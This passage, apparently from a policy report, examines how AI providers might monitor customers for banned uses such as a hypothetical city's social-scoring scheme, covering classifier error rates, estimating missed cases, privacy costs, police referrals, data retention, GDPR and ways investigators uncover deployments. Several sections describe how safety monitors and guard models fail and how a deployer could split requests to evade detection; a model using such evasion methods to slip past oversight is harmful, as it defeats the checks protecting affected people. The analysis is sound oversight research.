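Accuracy can be much lower on unfamiliar examples than on familiar ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested several guard models, which are classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe, on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91% on the public prompts to 34% on the new ones. Another model's accuracy fell by only about six percentage points. One likely explanation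 is that Qwen3Guard was trained on the public prompts or similar ones.

Suppose the invented screen catches 40% of real cases instead of the 80% it caught in testing. After the second check, the provider would have 18 cases instead of 36, and nothing in the review queue would reveal the problem. If the provider trusted its tests, it would assume that 18 was 72% of the total and estimate that only 25 customers were breaking the rule, half the true number.

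### How the example compares with published error rates

The screen's 0.5% false-positive rate looks optimistic beside most published figures. With the rates from SecureBio's test of Astra, the screen would flag 41 real cases and 23,500 innocent customers, and only 3% of the flags left after the second check would be real. But testers often choose harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, as Pramod and colleagues did. Most businesses send a model invoices and emails, which look nothing like a scoring scheme, so 0.5% across all customers may be achievable.

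Published error rates usually apply to single requests or conversations and do not carry over to accounts. Suppose an excellent classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000. If its errors are independent, a customer that sends 10,000 harmless requests a month has a 63% chance of at least one false flag that month. A provider that opened a case after any flag would be investigating most of its large customers. It should instead look at the share of each account's requests that the classifier flags.

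A monitor's measured performance can also depend heavily on what counts as a catch. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports one run of a defence against planted instructions. If sending an item to a human counted as catching it, the false-positive rate was 11.7% and recall was 95%. Otherwise, they were 1.5% and under 1%. The system sent 68.5% of all traffic to a reviewer, which none of its standard metrics showed. Anyone who buys or audits a monitor should ask what share of traffic it sends to reviewers.

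Small tests can miss false positives entirely. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 300 harmless examples, its true error rate could still be about 1%, which would wrongly flag 5,000 of the provider's customers. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, handles this well by calculating precision from the pessimistic end of each error range. It does this for cases where 1%, 5% or 10% of messages are harmful, but those rates are at least 100 times higher than the one in the example. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested whether language models could predict unethical behaviour before it happened, assuming that 8% of cases were bad. No model both caught at least three quarters of the bad cases and was right in at least 70% of its alarms.

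Providers publish little about their mistakes on real customers. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for January to June 2026. Anthropic had reported 1.45 million bans for the previous six months. The company reversed about 11% of appealed bans, but only 0.4% of all bans. Neither percentage is a false-positive rate, because calculating one would require knowing how many accounts were innocent and how many wrongly banned people never appealed.

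### Estimating the cases nobody found

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. If 30% of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about 30% of all the fish. A provider with two ways of finding violations can estimate how many it misses in a similar way.

Suppose a provider's monitoring finds 12 confirmed cases in a year, outside complaints lead it to 10, and 3 cases are on both lists. Monitoring caught 3 of the 10 cases that people complained about, or 30%. If it caught 30% of all cases, the total is 12 / 0.3 = 40. The provider knows of 19 different cases, so it has missed about 21.

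This formula tends to overestimate when the overlap is small. The usual remedy, the Chapman correction, adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, which gives 13 × 11 / 4 − 1, or about 35.

Either way, the estimate is rough. The standard formula for its uncertainty gives a 95% range of 14 to 56, and the provider already knows of 19, so the useful range is 19 to 56. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies the same formulas to two searches through a sample of 2,000 markets. The searches found 49 and 56 relevant markets, with 30 in common, which gave an estimate of 91 and a much narrower range of 78 to 104. The provider has only three shared cases, so one missed match can change its estimate a lot. If its staff fail to notice that a complaint about Veldmar's childcare office and a flagged account in the name of a software contractor are the same case, the overlap drops to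 2 and the simple estimate rises from 40 to 60.

The method assumes that being on one list makes a case no more likely to be on the other, which is rarely true of rule-breaking. Suppose there are 60 cases, 20 careless and 40 discreet. Monitoring catches half of the careless ones and 5% of the discreet ones, 12 in total. Complaints catch 40% and 5%, 10 in total. About 4 cases, nearly all of them careless, will be on both lists, so the formula gives 30, half the true number. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that this kind of dependence is common in disease surveillance and leads to underestimates.

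The provider's procedures can also distort the estimate. If staff examine an account because of a complaint and then record it as found by monitoring, the overlap grows and the estimate comes out too low. If the provider closes accounts as soon as monitoring finds them, nobody will complain about them later, and the estimate comes out too high. Staff should record how they first learned of each case and whether the other channel would have found it independently.

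No correction can add the cases that neither channel could ever find. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies these methods to deaths in Gaza, explains that researchers see only people who appear on at least one list and have to extrapolate to the rest. That extrapolation works only if the missing cases had some chance of appearing on a list. A city has no chance of being found if it splits its requests so that no grade ever reaches the provider and the families never learn that they were graded. The formula would give 40 whether there were no such cities or a hundred.

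### Checking a random sample

A provider can avoid some of these assumptions by investigating a random sample of accounts, whether or not they look suspicious. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) calls such a sample an "anchor stream". It can replace one of the two lists, and because it is chosen at random, the other list cannot influence it. But this works poorly when violations are rare. If 50 customers in 500,000 are breaking the rule, a random sample of 5,000 will contain an average of 0.5 violators.

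Dobi and colleagues reduce this problem by sampling risky content more often and weighting each item to correct for the oversampling. Every item has some chance of selection, including those the risk model scores as safe. They also correct for labelling mistakes by subtracting the false-positive rate from the measured share of violations and dividing by recall minus the false-positive rate. If reviewers find violations in 0.3% of a sample, wrongly flag 0.1% of innocent accounts and catch 90% of real violations, the true share is about 0.22%. Dobi and colleagues also found that the number of confirmed user reports corresponded only weakly to how common violations were, so a low number of complaints may not mean that violations are rare.

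For the invented provider, this might mean investigating 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts that scored just below the threshold, and 1,000 of the remaining 487,000 or so. Two cases in the group near the threshold would represent about 20 missed violations, and would give the provider a good reason to lower the threshold. The estimate for the other group would be much less precise, because each case found there would represent about 487. If reviewers found none, that group could still contain nearly 1,500 violations.

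## What monitoring costs in privacy, and how to reduce it

A provider that investigates a random sample of accounts opens the records of customers whom nobody suspects. Ordinary monitoring does this on a larger scale, though mostly with software. To find out whether Veldmar grades families on their fines and social media posts, the provider has to process those fines and posts, along with requests from hospitals, law firms and newspapers. A system that can search all this for signs of social scoring can also search it for other things. If a government wanted a list of everyone who had asked for help with a protest leaflet, a provider with good monitoring could probably produce one in an afternoon.

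The provider can therefore carry out surveillance itself, often on a larger scale than any customer it checks. Veldmar has files on 600 families, while a provider that serves forty such cities handles files on 24,000.

### Who bears the cost

Monitoring is meant to protect the families in Veldmar's queue, but it also exposes them to one more organisation. The parents have no contract with the provider and probably don't know that it has their data. If the provider keeps requests for 30 days, it creates a second copy of three years of their fines, complaints and posts.

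When the software flags an account, human reviewers read some of its requests. Most will be discreet, but one may live in Veldmar, and the parents cannot find out who read the requests.

Identity checks create another store of personal data. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, who had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age. A leak of an AI company's customer files could do more damage, because the files can link a passport to an account's requests. Such a leak could reveal the names of exiles who use a model to translate testimony to the government they fled.

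Banks have followed both know-your-customer rules and privacy rules for years, so a think tank's view, cited by Goemans and colleagues, that the two conflict for cloud companies seems too strong. But banks can point to a statute that requires them to check identities. An AI company that collects passports by choice needs some other legal ground.

Monitoring will lead some people to use the models less or stop using them. Lawyers and journalists have good reason to keep client files and information about sources out of a model if a stranger may read them. Their work can also look like surveillance. If a reporter asks a model to sort a leaked police database of protesters, the requests will contain many names, social media posts and political labels, much like a surveillance operator's requests. The people best placed to expose a surveillance scheme are therefore among the most likely to be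 flagged.

### From a flagged chat to the police

Monitoring can also lead to a visit from the police. According to OpenAI's August 2025 blog post *Helping people when they need it most*, when the company's software detects a user planning to harm others, a small team reads the conversations and can ban the account. If the team finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, it may inform the police. The company said it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. Al-Sibai reported in the news site Futurism that people were furious about the disclosure.

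Six months later, ministers were instead angry that OpenAI had not reported a user to the police. In June 2025 its software had flagged a Canadian user who described violent scenarios to ChatGPT. Roughly a dozen employees discussed the posts, and some wanted to notify the authorities, according to Decoder.ca's *OpenAI Debated Police Warning in Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The company banned the account but did not contact the police, because it saw no credible and imminent plan. In February 2026 police alleged that the user, an 18-year-old, had killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had also argued that too many referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*,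 a page critical of the company by the law firm Edelson.

Canada's justice minister said that OpenAI had to change or the government would regulate AI companies. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, replied in a letter to the minister for AI that the company had already made its criteria more flexible, so that it could refer a user to police even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the June 2025 account. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, regular reviews of its detection thresholds and better detection of banned users who return. The suspect had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the name became public. These promises are reasonable after eight deaths, but each means more monitoring. To recognise a banned user who returns, the company has to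 keep details that identify people it no longer serves.

In another case, a referral probably protected someone. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that a 25-year-old in Florida told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May 2026 federal agents gave the local sheriff two months of his chats, and police found that he had also been harassing the woman directly. In August he pleaded guilty to three felony charges and received eight years' probation. The file contained only his messages, not the model's replies. 박's *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026) reports that he had also told ChatGPT he had bought guns, which his lawyer later denied. Police still have to establish whether what someone typed is true.

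*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 and plans to publish its first Community Safety Report early in 2027. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) objects that the company gave no baseline for the figure. A useful report would also include how many conversations staff read and how many referrals were mistaken. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says users can appeal a ban, but an appeal cannot undo a police visit prompted by a referral.

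The Canadian law professor Michael Geist opposes making AI companies liable for failing to report private chats to the police, because it would undermine privacy and encourage more monitoring. He is probably right about the incentive, since a company that is liable for missed cases but not for needless referrals will lower its threshold for reporting.

Referrals of this kind would not help the families in Veldmar, since losing a childcare place is not imminent physical harm. But a company with a channel to the police will come under pressure to use it for other purposes, and where the police run the surveillance, the company would be reporting to the deployer.

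### The order that stopped deletion

A provider can also lose control over how long it keeps data. In May 2025 a federal court in New York hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". Days later the court refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to the law firm Duane Morris' summary, *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*.

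Until then, OpenAI had erased deleted chats, and the API requests and answers it logged, within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and the API, but not ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu or API customers with a zero data retention agreement. OpenAI was a party to the case and called the demand baseless, but the law firm's timeline supports the main facts.

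The duty ended on 26 September 2025. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, describes the 9 October order that released the company. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and any data related to accounts the Times had flagged. In October the company said it still held some data from April to September 2025, which only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

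If Veldmar had sent its requests through the ordinary API that spring, data about its families could have stayed in storage because of a dispute about newspaper articles. This would not have protected the families, because OpenAI could use the data only to meet its legal obligations. A court can override a provider's promise to delete data after 30 days, so data are safer if the provider never stores them.

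After the court order, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an "AI privilege" (VentureBeat, *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*), an idea similar to the confidentiality between lawyers and clients. Such a privilege could keep courts and police from reading chats, but the provider's own staff could still read them unless it also bound the provider.

### Text messages in Denmark

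Denmark is a close comparison, because its telecom companies examined private traffic for a good purpose and a regulator then reviewed what they had done. In 2023 the government and the telecom industry agreed to fight digital fraud, partly by filtering text messages. Under the October 2024 plan, software would block obvious scams, and as a rule nobody would read the messages. The regulator, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, relied on that assumption when it assessed the plan.

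In practice, machine learning grouped mass-sent messages with the same content into possible campaigns. An employee then decided whether each campaign was fraud, and if it was, the system blocked similar messages. This required the companies to store messages for short periods and let staff read some of them. In summer 2025, the companies concluded that they could not filter messages effectively within the original plan, and they stopped storing and reading them.

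The regulator, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, closed its cases on 27 April 2026 in decisions all titled *Afslutning af tilsyn vedr. filtrering af SMS-beskeder* (2026). The table compares three of the companies.

| Company | Period of storage | Staff with access | Details masked in what reviewers saw | Messages filtered out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telenor | 20 January to 10 July 2025 | 3 technical, 7 operational | Phone, bank and other numbers, email addresses, parts of links | About 851,000 |
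| TDC | 16 October 2024 to 4 July 2025 | 9 technical, 4 operational | Sender's and recipient's numbers | About 13.3 million |
| Hi3G | 10 December 2024 to 23 June 2025 | 4 operational | Recipient's number | No figure given |

The regulator accepted that filtering fraud is a legitimate purpose. But it found storing and reading messages so intrusive that both needed a clear legal basis, which the confidentiality rule in Danish telecom law did not provide. It did not criticise the companies for either practice, because the wording of the law was uncertain and the companies had kept storage short and stopped voluntarily. They had also limited access to a few authorised employees, who saw mainly masked, mass-sent messages.

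It did criticise two other failures. The companies had logged their employees' use of the system, but nobody had checked the logs, and Digitaliseringsstyrelsen considered regular spot checks the minimum. The companies had also let the project change gradually from a filter with no human readers into one that needed storage and reviewers, without first deciding whether this was still legal.

An AI provider should expect the same drift. It may promise customers that only software will examine their requests, then find that the software's results are unreliable unless a person checks them. If the promise is in the contract, the provider should decide in advance what to do when that happens.

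The comparison has limits. Fraudsters send the same text to thousands of people, so reviewers could judge a campaign without seeing private conversations. Scam messages are also common (TDC alone filtered out millions), while illegal scoring schemes are probably rare. Telecom companies also have a special duty to keep communications confidential, which probably does not apply in the same form to an AI company, which answers requests itself. Monitoring AI customers would therefore bring less benefit than filtering scam texts, but it may face a less strict rule.

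### What data protection law requires of the provider

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. When Veldmar sends family files to a model, the city is normally the controller and the provider is its processor. The city has asked the provider to return a grade, but probably not to look for breaches of Article 5.

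If the provider searches the files to enforce its own terms, it is pursuing its own purpose, and the GDPR treats a processor that decides on purposes and means as a controller for that processing. The provider then needs its own legal basis, must inform people about the processing unless an exception applies, and is responsible for mistakes. Its usual basis would be a legitimate interest, which requires that the processing be necessary and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh the provider's. A clause in which Veldmar accepts monitoring helps with the city but isn't consent from the parents.

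The provider could remain a processor by having customers instruct it to monitor. But it would then be monitoring Veldmar on the city's own behalf, and the city could withdraw the instruction as soon as the monitoring became awkward.

The GDPR also restricts the use of sensitive data, including data that reveal health, religion or political opinions, and a legitimate interest alone does not justify using them. A post that makes fun of the mayor may reveal a political opinion, and a neighbour's complaint may mention an illness. An exception might cover posts that the parents clearly made public, but probably not the complaint. Monitoring software has to process a request to detect sensitive data in it, so a provider that screens every request will eventually process such data. Its lawyers should settle the legal basis before the screening starts.

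A processor must also tell the controller immediately if it believes an instruction breaks data protection law, so a provider that notices the Veldmar scheme may have to tell Veldmar. The rule does not require the provider to look for such schemes or to tell the families.

Three further principles shape what monitoring may involve:

- **Necessity.** The provider should not read requests if it can get the answer in a less intrusive way, for example by asking the city what the grades are for.
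- **Minimisation.** It should use no more data than the question needs. A reviewer who wants to know whether the program rates households does not need the parents' names.
- **Limited retention.** It should delete the data once they have served their purpose. Keeping all requests for a year in case a better classifier comes along would be hard to defend.

The Danish regulator wanted a clear legal basis before companies stored and read messages. AI providers can point to the European Commission's guidelines, but these are not binding and do not say what a provider may store. Lawmakers could help providers and customers by settling what providers may store and on what legal basis.

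### Seeing less, and what it misses

Every way of reducing the intrusion also affects recall, though some cost much less than others.

**Usage records.** A provider can limit monitoring to billing data. This reveals almost nothing about the families, but Veldmar would look like any office sorting invoices, and the provider would miss nearly all scoring schemes. Billing data is useful mainly for deciding which customers to question.

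The provider can limit screening to customers who make decisions about people, such as landlords and welfare offices. Suppose these are 25,000 of the invented provider's 500,000 customers and include 40 of its 50 violators. With the same error rates, the screen flags 32 violators and about 125 innocent customers, compared with 40 and 2,500 when it covers everyone. Recall falls from 80% to 64%, while precision rises from 1.6% to about 20%. In practice, the false-positive rate would probably be higher in this group, because lawful welfare offices send requests much like Veldmar's. The screen would also miss any violator that described its business as "software".

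**Storage after a flag.** Goemans and colleagues describe an automated system that keeps and inspects logs only when a high-precision signal points to a specific misuse, such as work on a pathogen. Requests about social scoring give no such signal, so the provider would have to raise its threshold, which in the earlier example cut the cases found from 40 to 25. It would also have no logs from before the flag. That would matter little for finding Veldmar, whose program sends hundreds of similar requests, but the provider could not say how many families the city graded in earlier years.

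Goemans and colleagues also suggest combining signals, so that suspicious content together with a jump in computing use could justify opening the logs. Veldmar's computing use, billed at less than €20, would be too small to cause such a jump.

If a classifier records features of each request, the provider can discard the text and still add up the features across an account, so a scheme like Veldmar's would remain visible. But without the text, nobody can check whether the classifier was right, run a better classifier on old requests or show a customer why the system flagged a request. Bengio and colleagues note that monitoring can also work on a model's internal computations, which might produce such records without a separate program reading the text.

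*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence, from a different field, on how much recall selective checking loses. The team built detectors for model behaviour that could harm users psychologically, such as claiming to have emotions. The detectors read only the model's answers, which limits the need to label users' own messages. A classifier that needs little compute picked out likely cases, and a large language model judged only those.

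| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judges every answer | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Cheap classifier first, language model judges what it picks out | 0.86 | 0.76 |

The first step, which takes little compute, cut the language model's workload by 97.1% on WildChat, a collection of real conversations. The recall figures come from synthetic answers labelled by one person, so they may not hold for real traffic, but they do show that selective checking doesn't have to miss much. Reading only the answers would work poorly for scoring schemes like Veldmar's, in which the model answers with a single letter. It might work for a scheme in which the model describes people at length.

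Aggregate clustering tools such as Anthropic's Clio would probably miss Veldmar because they leave out small groups. If the provider allowed smaller groups, it would find more schemes, but the summaries would start to point to individual customers.

**Sealed hardware.** Confidential computing uses processors that keep data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's operator cannot read it, and that can prove to outsiders which program is running. A provider could run the model and a classifier inside this sealed area and let out only a flag. In principle this would not reduce the classifier's recall, but staff could not read the flagged request, so they would need the customer's cooperation or public sources to check the flag. Goemans and colleagues think that monitoring highly confidential work may require advances in this technology, and they doubt that monitoring on the required scale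 would be legally and commercially viable.

**Zero data retention.** The 2025 court order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had stored nothing that it could preserve. However, the provider cannot look up these customers' past requests. A contract could allow storage for a short time after a serious flag, which would restore some of that ability but weaken the promise to store nothing.

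**Independent audit.** An auditor can check who opened which records and why, which the Danish companies failed to do. Auditing does not lower recall, and the auditor can do most of the work from access logs without reading customers' requests. An audit does not reduce what the provider stores, so it works best alongside one of the other measures.

A masked view like the one Danish reviewers used could also work for programs that send the same instruction many times. The reviewer would see Veldmar's instruction once, with labels such as "surname", "parking fines" and "social media post" in place of each family's data, and could still see that the program rates households using data from unrelated sources. Software could also report whether the inserted files repeat, which would help clear the university team testing for discrimination. The view would hide schemes whose revealing details are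 in the inserted text, and it would not work for staff who type their requests by hand.

### The case against broad monitoring and the case for it

Opponents of broad monitoring can point out that if one customer in 10,000 runs a prohibited deployment, the provider examines the requests of 9,999 others to find it. Few people would let the post office open every letter to catch a few landlords who break the law. Monitoring also tends to be used for more purposes over time, as police referrals show. And a customer that wants to hide can download an open-weight model, so the provider ends up monitoring those who stayed.

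Supporters can answer that the families have no other protection, since the parents don't know about the grades and the city thinks it is doing nothing wrong. Most illegal schemes may also be careless rather than hidden, and if so, their operators have no reason to move to another model. The provider may be the only outsider who could notice a scheme like this one in its normal work.

Whether monitoring justifies the loss of privacy depends heavily on how common such schemes are. In the main example, the provider's two checks found 36 real schemes. If each one pushed 90 families to the back of a queue, stopping them all would protect 3,240 families a year, but staff would read about 30,000 requests from innocent customers. If there were only five schemes among the customers, staff would read almost as many requests to protect around 300 families. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth,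 which is a good reason to start with limited monitoring and extend it only if it finds something.

The design of monitoring affects privacy as much as its scale does. Most privacy objections are to storing requests and having people read them, while most of the benefit comes from detecting repeated patterns. A provider can get much of that benefit with far less intrusion by screening requests as they arrive, keeping only a few features and showing staff masked templates. Opponents can still object that the capability exists and that a government could order the provider to use it differently. No design fully resolves that objection, though sealed hardware and short retention make such an order harder to carry out.

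### Proportionality in the childcare office

European courts usually ask whether an intrusion has a legitimate aim, whether it is suitable for that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would be enough, and whether the benefit justifies the harm. A provider can ask the same questions about monitoring Veldmar's account.

A provider has a legitimate aim if it searches files for breaches of its terms or of Article 5, but not if it searches them for posts that criticise it.

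Monitoring can find the city's scheme if each request contains a family's record and asks for a grade. But if the program splits up the work so that no grade reaches the provider, reading the requests would expose the families' data, probably without revealing the scheme. The provider should then stop reading the requests and ask the city about its program.

The provider can start with the least intrusive method and move to the next only if needed. It first counts features across the account, without storing any text. If the count shows hundreds of named households and a rating for each, a reviewer looks at the masked template. If the purpose is still unclear, the provider writes to the city. A reviewer should open unmasked requests only if the city's answer is evasive or contradicts the template, and a dozen of the 600 should be enough.

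The benefit seems to justify the harm to privacy, and most parents would probably agree if anyone could ask them. At worst, one or two employees bound to secrecy read about twelve families' files, while the scheme sends 90 families to the back of the queue every year. It would be much harder to justify storing every request from all 500,000 customers for a year so that a reviewer could look up Veldmar's months later.

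The provider also has to decide what to keep. If the city shows that it tested the program on invented families and never used the grades, the provider should delete the text and record only that it cleared the account and when to check it again.

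## Finding a deployment without the provider's help

Suppose Veldmar stops renting its model. The city's IT staff download an open-weight model and run the same childcare program on a server in the town hall. No AI company now has any record of the grades, so an investigator has to start from the families, the city's paperwork or the server. The move also helps the investigator in one way, because the model, the instruction, the data and the queue are now all in one building.

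### Complaints from the people affected

Anyone with reason to believe somebody has broken the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The complainant does not have to be a victim, so a parents' association can complain in its own name.

But somebody has to notice something first, and the people affected may not know that an algorithm was involved. Udbetaling Danmark, Denmark's benefits agency, uses algorithms to pick people for fraud checks. According to BABL AI's *Denmark’s Automated Welfare System Under Fire for Surveillance and Discrimination*, which summarises an Amnesty International report, the agency does not consistently tell people that an algorithm flagged them, which makes decisions harder to challenge. A question tabled in the European Parliament, based on an allegation of social scoring rather than a finding, asked the Commission under what conditions the AI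 Act would ban the system.

A person who notices something suspicious also has to find the right authority. Individuals and organisations can complain to the AI Office about providers or deployers through an online form, described on the European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* page. The form accepts any official EU language, but it covers only AI systems that the AI Office alone supervises. These are mainly systems from the same company as the underlying model and systems inside very large platforms. It would be the wrong form for Veldmar's parents, because the city wrote its own program. The AI Office tells complainants if a case is outside its remit, and with their consent it may pass the complaint to a national authority. A parent who doesn't know which software the city uses should give that consent when filing.

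The form requires the country, a detailed description of the alleged breach, and the complainant's name and contact details. The AI Office says it needs these details to assess and handle the complaint. This is reasonable, since nobody could check a claim that a family lost its place in the queue without knowing which family. The AI Office keeps complaints confidential, and it accepts anonymous reports through a separate tool. Only people with a professional connection to the provider or deployer can use that tool, so it isn't open to a parent who is afraid of the childcare office.

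In Denmark, complaints about the Article 5 bans go to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, Datatilsynet and Domstolsstyrelsen, the three bodies named in Folketinget's *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens*, the Danish parliament's act supplementing the AI Act. Domstolsstyrelsen supervises the courts' use of AI outside their judicial work. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) notes that the act covers only the enforcement of Article 5.

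That limit explains a gap that B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* reported in August 2026. Denmark had no supervisor for the AI Act's new transparency rules, because the bill that would have named one lapsed with the March election. The chair of the Danish Data Ethics Council said that a person who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain. The gap did not cover social scoring, so a Danish parent who suspected it could still complain.

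### Requests for one's own data

Under the GDPR, people can ask any organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them, and ask where the data came from, who received it and why. If the organisation makes automated decisions about them, it must also explain the logic behind those decisions. It must answer within a month, or within three if the request is complex. The duty falls on the deployer, whoever supplied the model and wherever it runs.

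The wording of the request matters. If a parent asks "Do you use AI on my family?", the clerk may answer "no" in good faith. It is better to ask for:

- all the data that the office used to rank the application, with the source of each item
- every score, label or category attached to the household
- every date on which the family's position in the queue changed, with the reason

The city would struggle to argue that a grade is an internal matter. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, and a household's reliability grade is much like those comments.

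Some answers will still be incomplete. National law may allow authorities to withhold information that would undermine fraud checks, and the city may black out the name of the neighbour who complained about noise. If the program saves only the new order of the queue, the city will have no grade to disclose. Even then, the parents should learn that the childcare office holds records of their parking fines, which is unusual enough to justify a complaint. One family's answer is little evidence of how others are treated, but finding the same unexplained fines in ten families' files would suggest a scheme.

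The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems. This right will probably be of little use until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, and it may not cover everybody who needs it. In the European Commission's 2025 consultation, respondents complained that the list of high-risk uses does not explicitly mention systems that manage access to welfare benefits and social housing, or clearly cover tenant screening.

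### Contracts, budgets and registers

Public bodies have to advertise large purchases. In the EU, a city has to publish its service contracts across the Union if their value exceeds a threshold of just over €200,000. Smaller contracts may appear on national or municipal sites, or only in the city's accounts.

Officials who buy a scoring system tend to describe the problem it solves, so "prioritisation", "risk indication", "fraud signals" and "integrated view of the resident" are better search terms than "artificial intelligence", which will find mostly chatbots. Budgets can help too, because a department that expects software to save money usually has to explain how.

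Veldmar would be hard to find this way. The model cost nothing, the city's own staff wrote the program, and the only purchase was perhaps a €15,000 server listed in the accounts as IT equipment. But the scheme needed data from two other departments, so someone probably wrote an agreement or at least an email about the transfer. A journalist can request such documents under freedom of information law. The most useful are the data protection impact assessment, the agreements between departments, the list of data fields that the program reads, and the text of the instruction to the model. Requests for named documents are harder to refuse than a general question about algorithms.

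Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020, and the Dutch government started a national one in December 2022. These registers depend largely on officials recognising that a program belongs there and choosing to list it, so a missing entry is weak evidence that no such program exists. An entry can also be true but misleading, as "Supports the processing of childcare applications" would be for Veldmar. The AI Act will require public authorities to register many high-risk systems in an EU database, but entries for law enforcement, migration and border control will go into a section that the public cannot see.

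### Databases of AI incidents

The largest attempt to collect known cases is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It uses AI to gather reports of harm from public sources, mainly the news. The European Commission reviewed all 3,791 incidents the monitor recorded from January 2024 to May 2025 to see whether the list of banned practices needed changing.

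Almost half of the incidents fell outside the AI Act or came under other EU laws. The Commission looked more closely at about 30%, roughly 1,140 incidents. About two thirds of those, or 760, either fell within Article 5 or were serious enough for the Commission to consider whether they did. Some of the summaries were too short for it to decide, so its report uses phrases such as "substantial part" instead of exact shares.

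A two-sentence summary of a news article rarely includes the facts that separate legal from illegal scoring, such as the input data. For example, the Commission's report mentions an algorithm that flagged people on housing benefits for fraud, which it groups with high-risk uses. If that algorithm had used the claimants' social media posts, it might have been social scoring. The figure of 760 is therefore not a count of illegal deployments. Many of the incidents also happened outside Europe.

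The monitor also cannot include schemes that journalists have not written about. It is more useful for finding products and suppliers that caused trouble in one country and may be on sale in another.

### How SyRI, Rotterdam's model and Clearview came to light

The Dutch government never hid the existence of SyRI (short for "system risk indication"). A law in force since 2014 allowed public bodies to combine 17 categories of data, including debts, taxes, housing and penalties, to pick out people for fraud investigations. In practice, cities used it in poor neighbourhoods. The ministry announced each project in the official gazette but did not notify residents individually, and it refused to publish the risk model because people might adapt their behaviour.

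Privacy organisations, a trade union and two well-known writers sued the Dutch state over SyRI in 2018, relying largely on the text of the law. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life, mainly because neither the residents nor the court could check how the system worked. SyRI had operated under that law for six years. The claimants won without ever seeing the model, which is encouraging for anyone facing a deployer that refuses to disclose one.

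From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam's welfare department used a different system, a model built by the consultancy Accenture that ranked the city's roughly 30,000 benefit recipients by their estimated risk of fraud. In 2021 the city's audit office warned that the model could produce biased results, and the city stopped using it later that year. The details emerged only in March 2023, when the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an analysis of the model. Their reporters had obtained the model file through freedom of information requests and found its training data inside other files the city had released. This let them change one fact about a person and see how the score changed. Being a woman, having children and struggling with Dutch all raised it.

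That test worked because Rotterdam's model performed only one task, so the file contained the scheme. Reporters who obtained Veldmar's model file would have a general language model that anybody can download. To repeat the test, they would also need the instruction and the list of data fields, so a request to a city that uses a language model should name both.

Clearview AI, a New York company founded in 2017, copied billions of faces from the web and sold searches to the police. In 2019, researchers obtained documents about the company through public records requests to American police departments, including a legal memo written to reassure its police customers. Kashmir Hill of The New York Times investigated and published the story on 18 January 2020, more than two years after the company started. To test the system, Hill had asked police officers to run her photo through it. Clearview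 then called some of them to ask whether they were talking to the media. Anyone who tests a live surveillance service should assume that its operator is monitoring the searches.

After the story, people in Europe could send the company access requests. Matthias Marx, a computer scientist in Hamburg, sent one in early 2020 and received pictures of himself that he had never given to Clearview. He complained, and in January 2021 Hamburg's data protection authority ordered the company to delete the numerical code representing his face. The Italian, Greek and French authorities each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

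Lawyers, auditors and reporters found the systems in laws, public records and files. None of the three investigations seems to have started with a person who had lost something because of the system. Privacy law was enough to act against SyRI and Clearview years before the AI Act existed.

### Examining apps and servers

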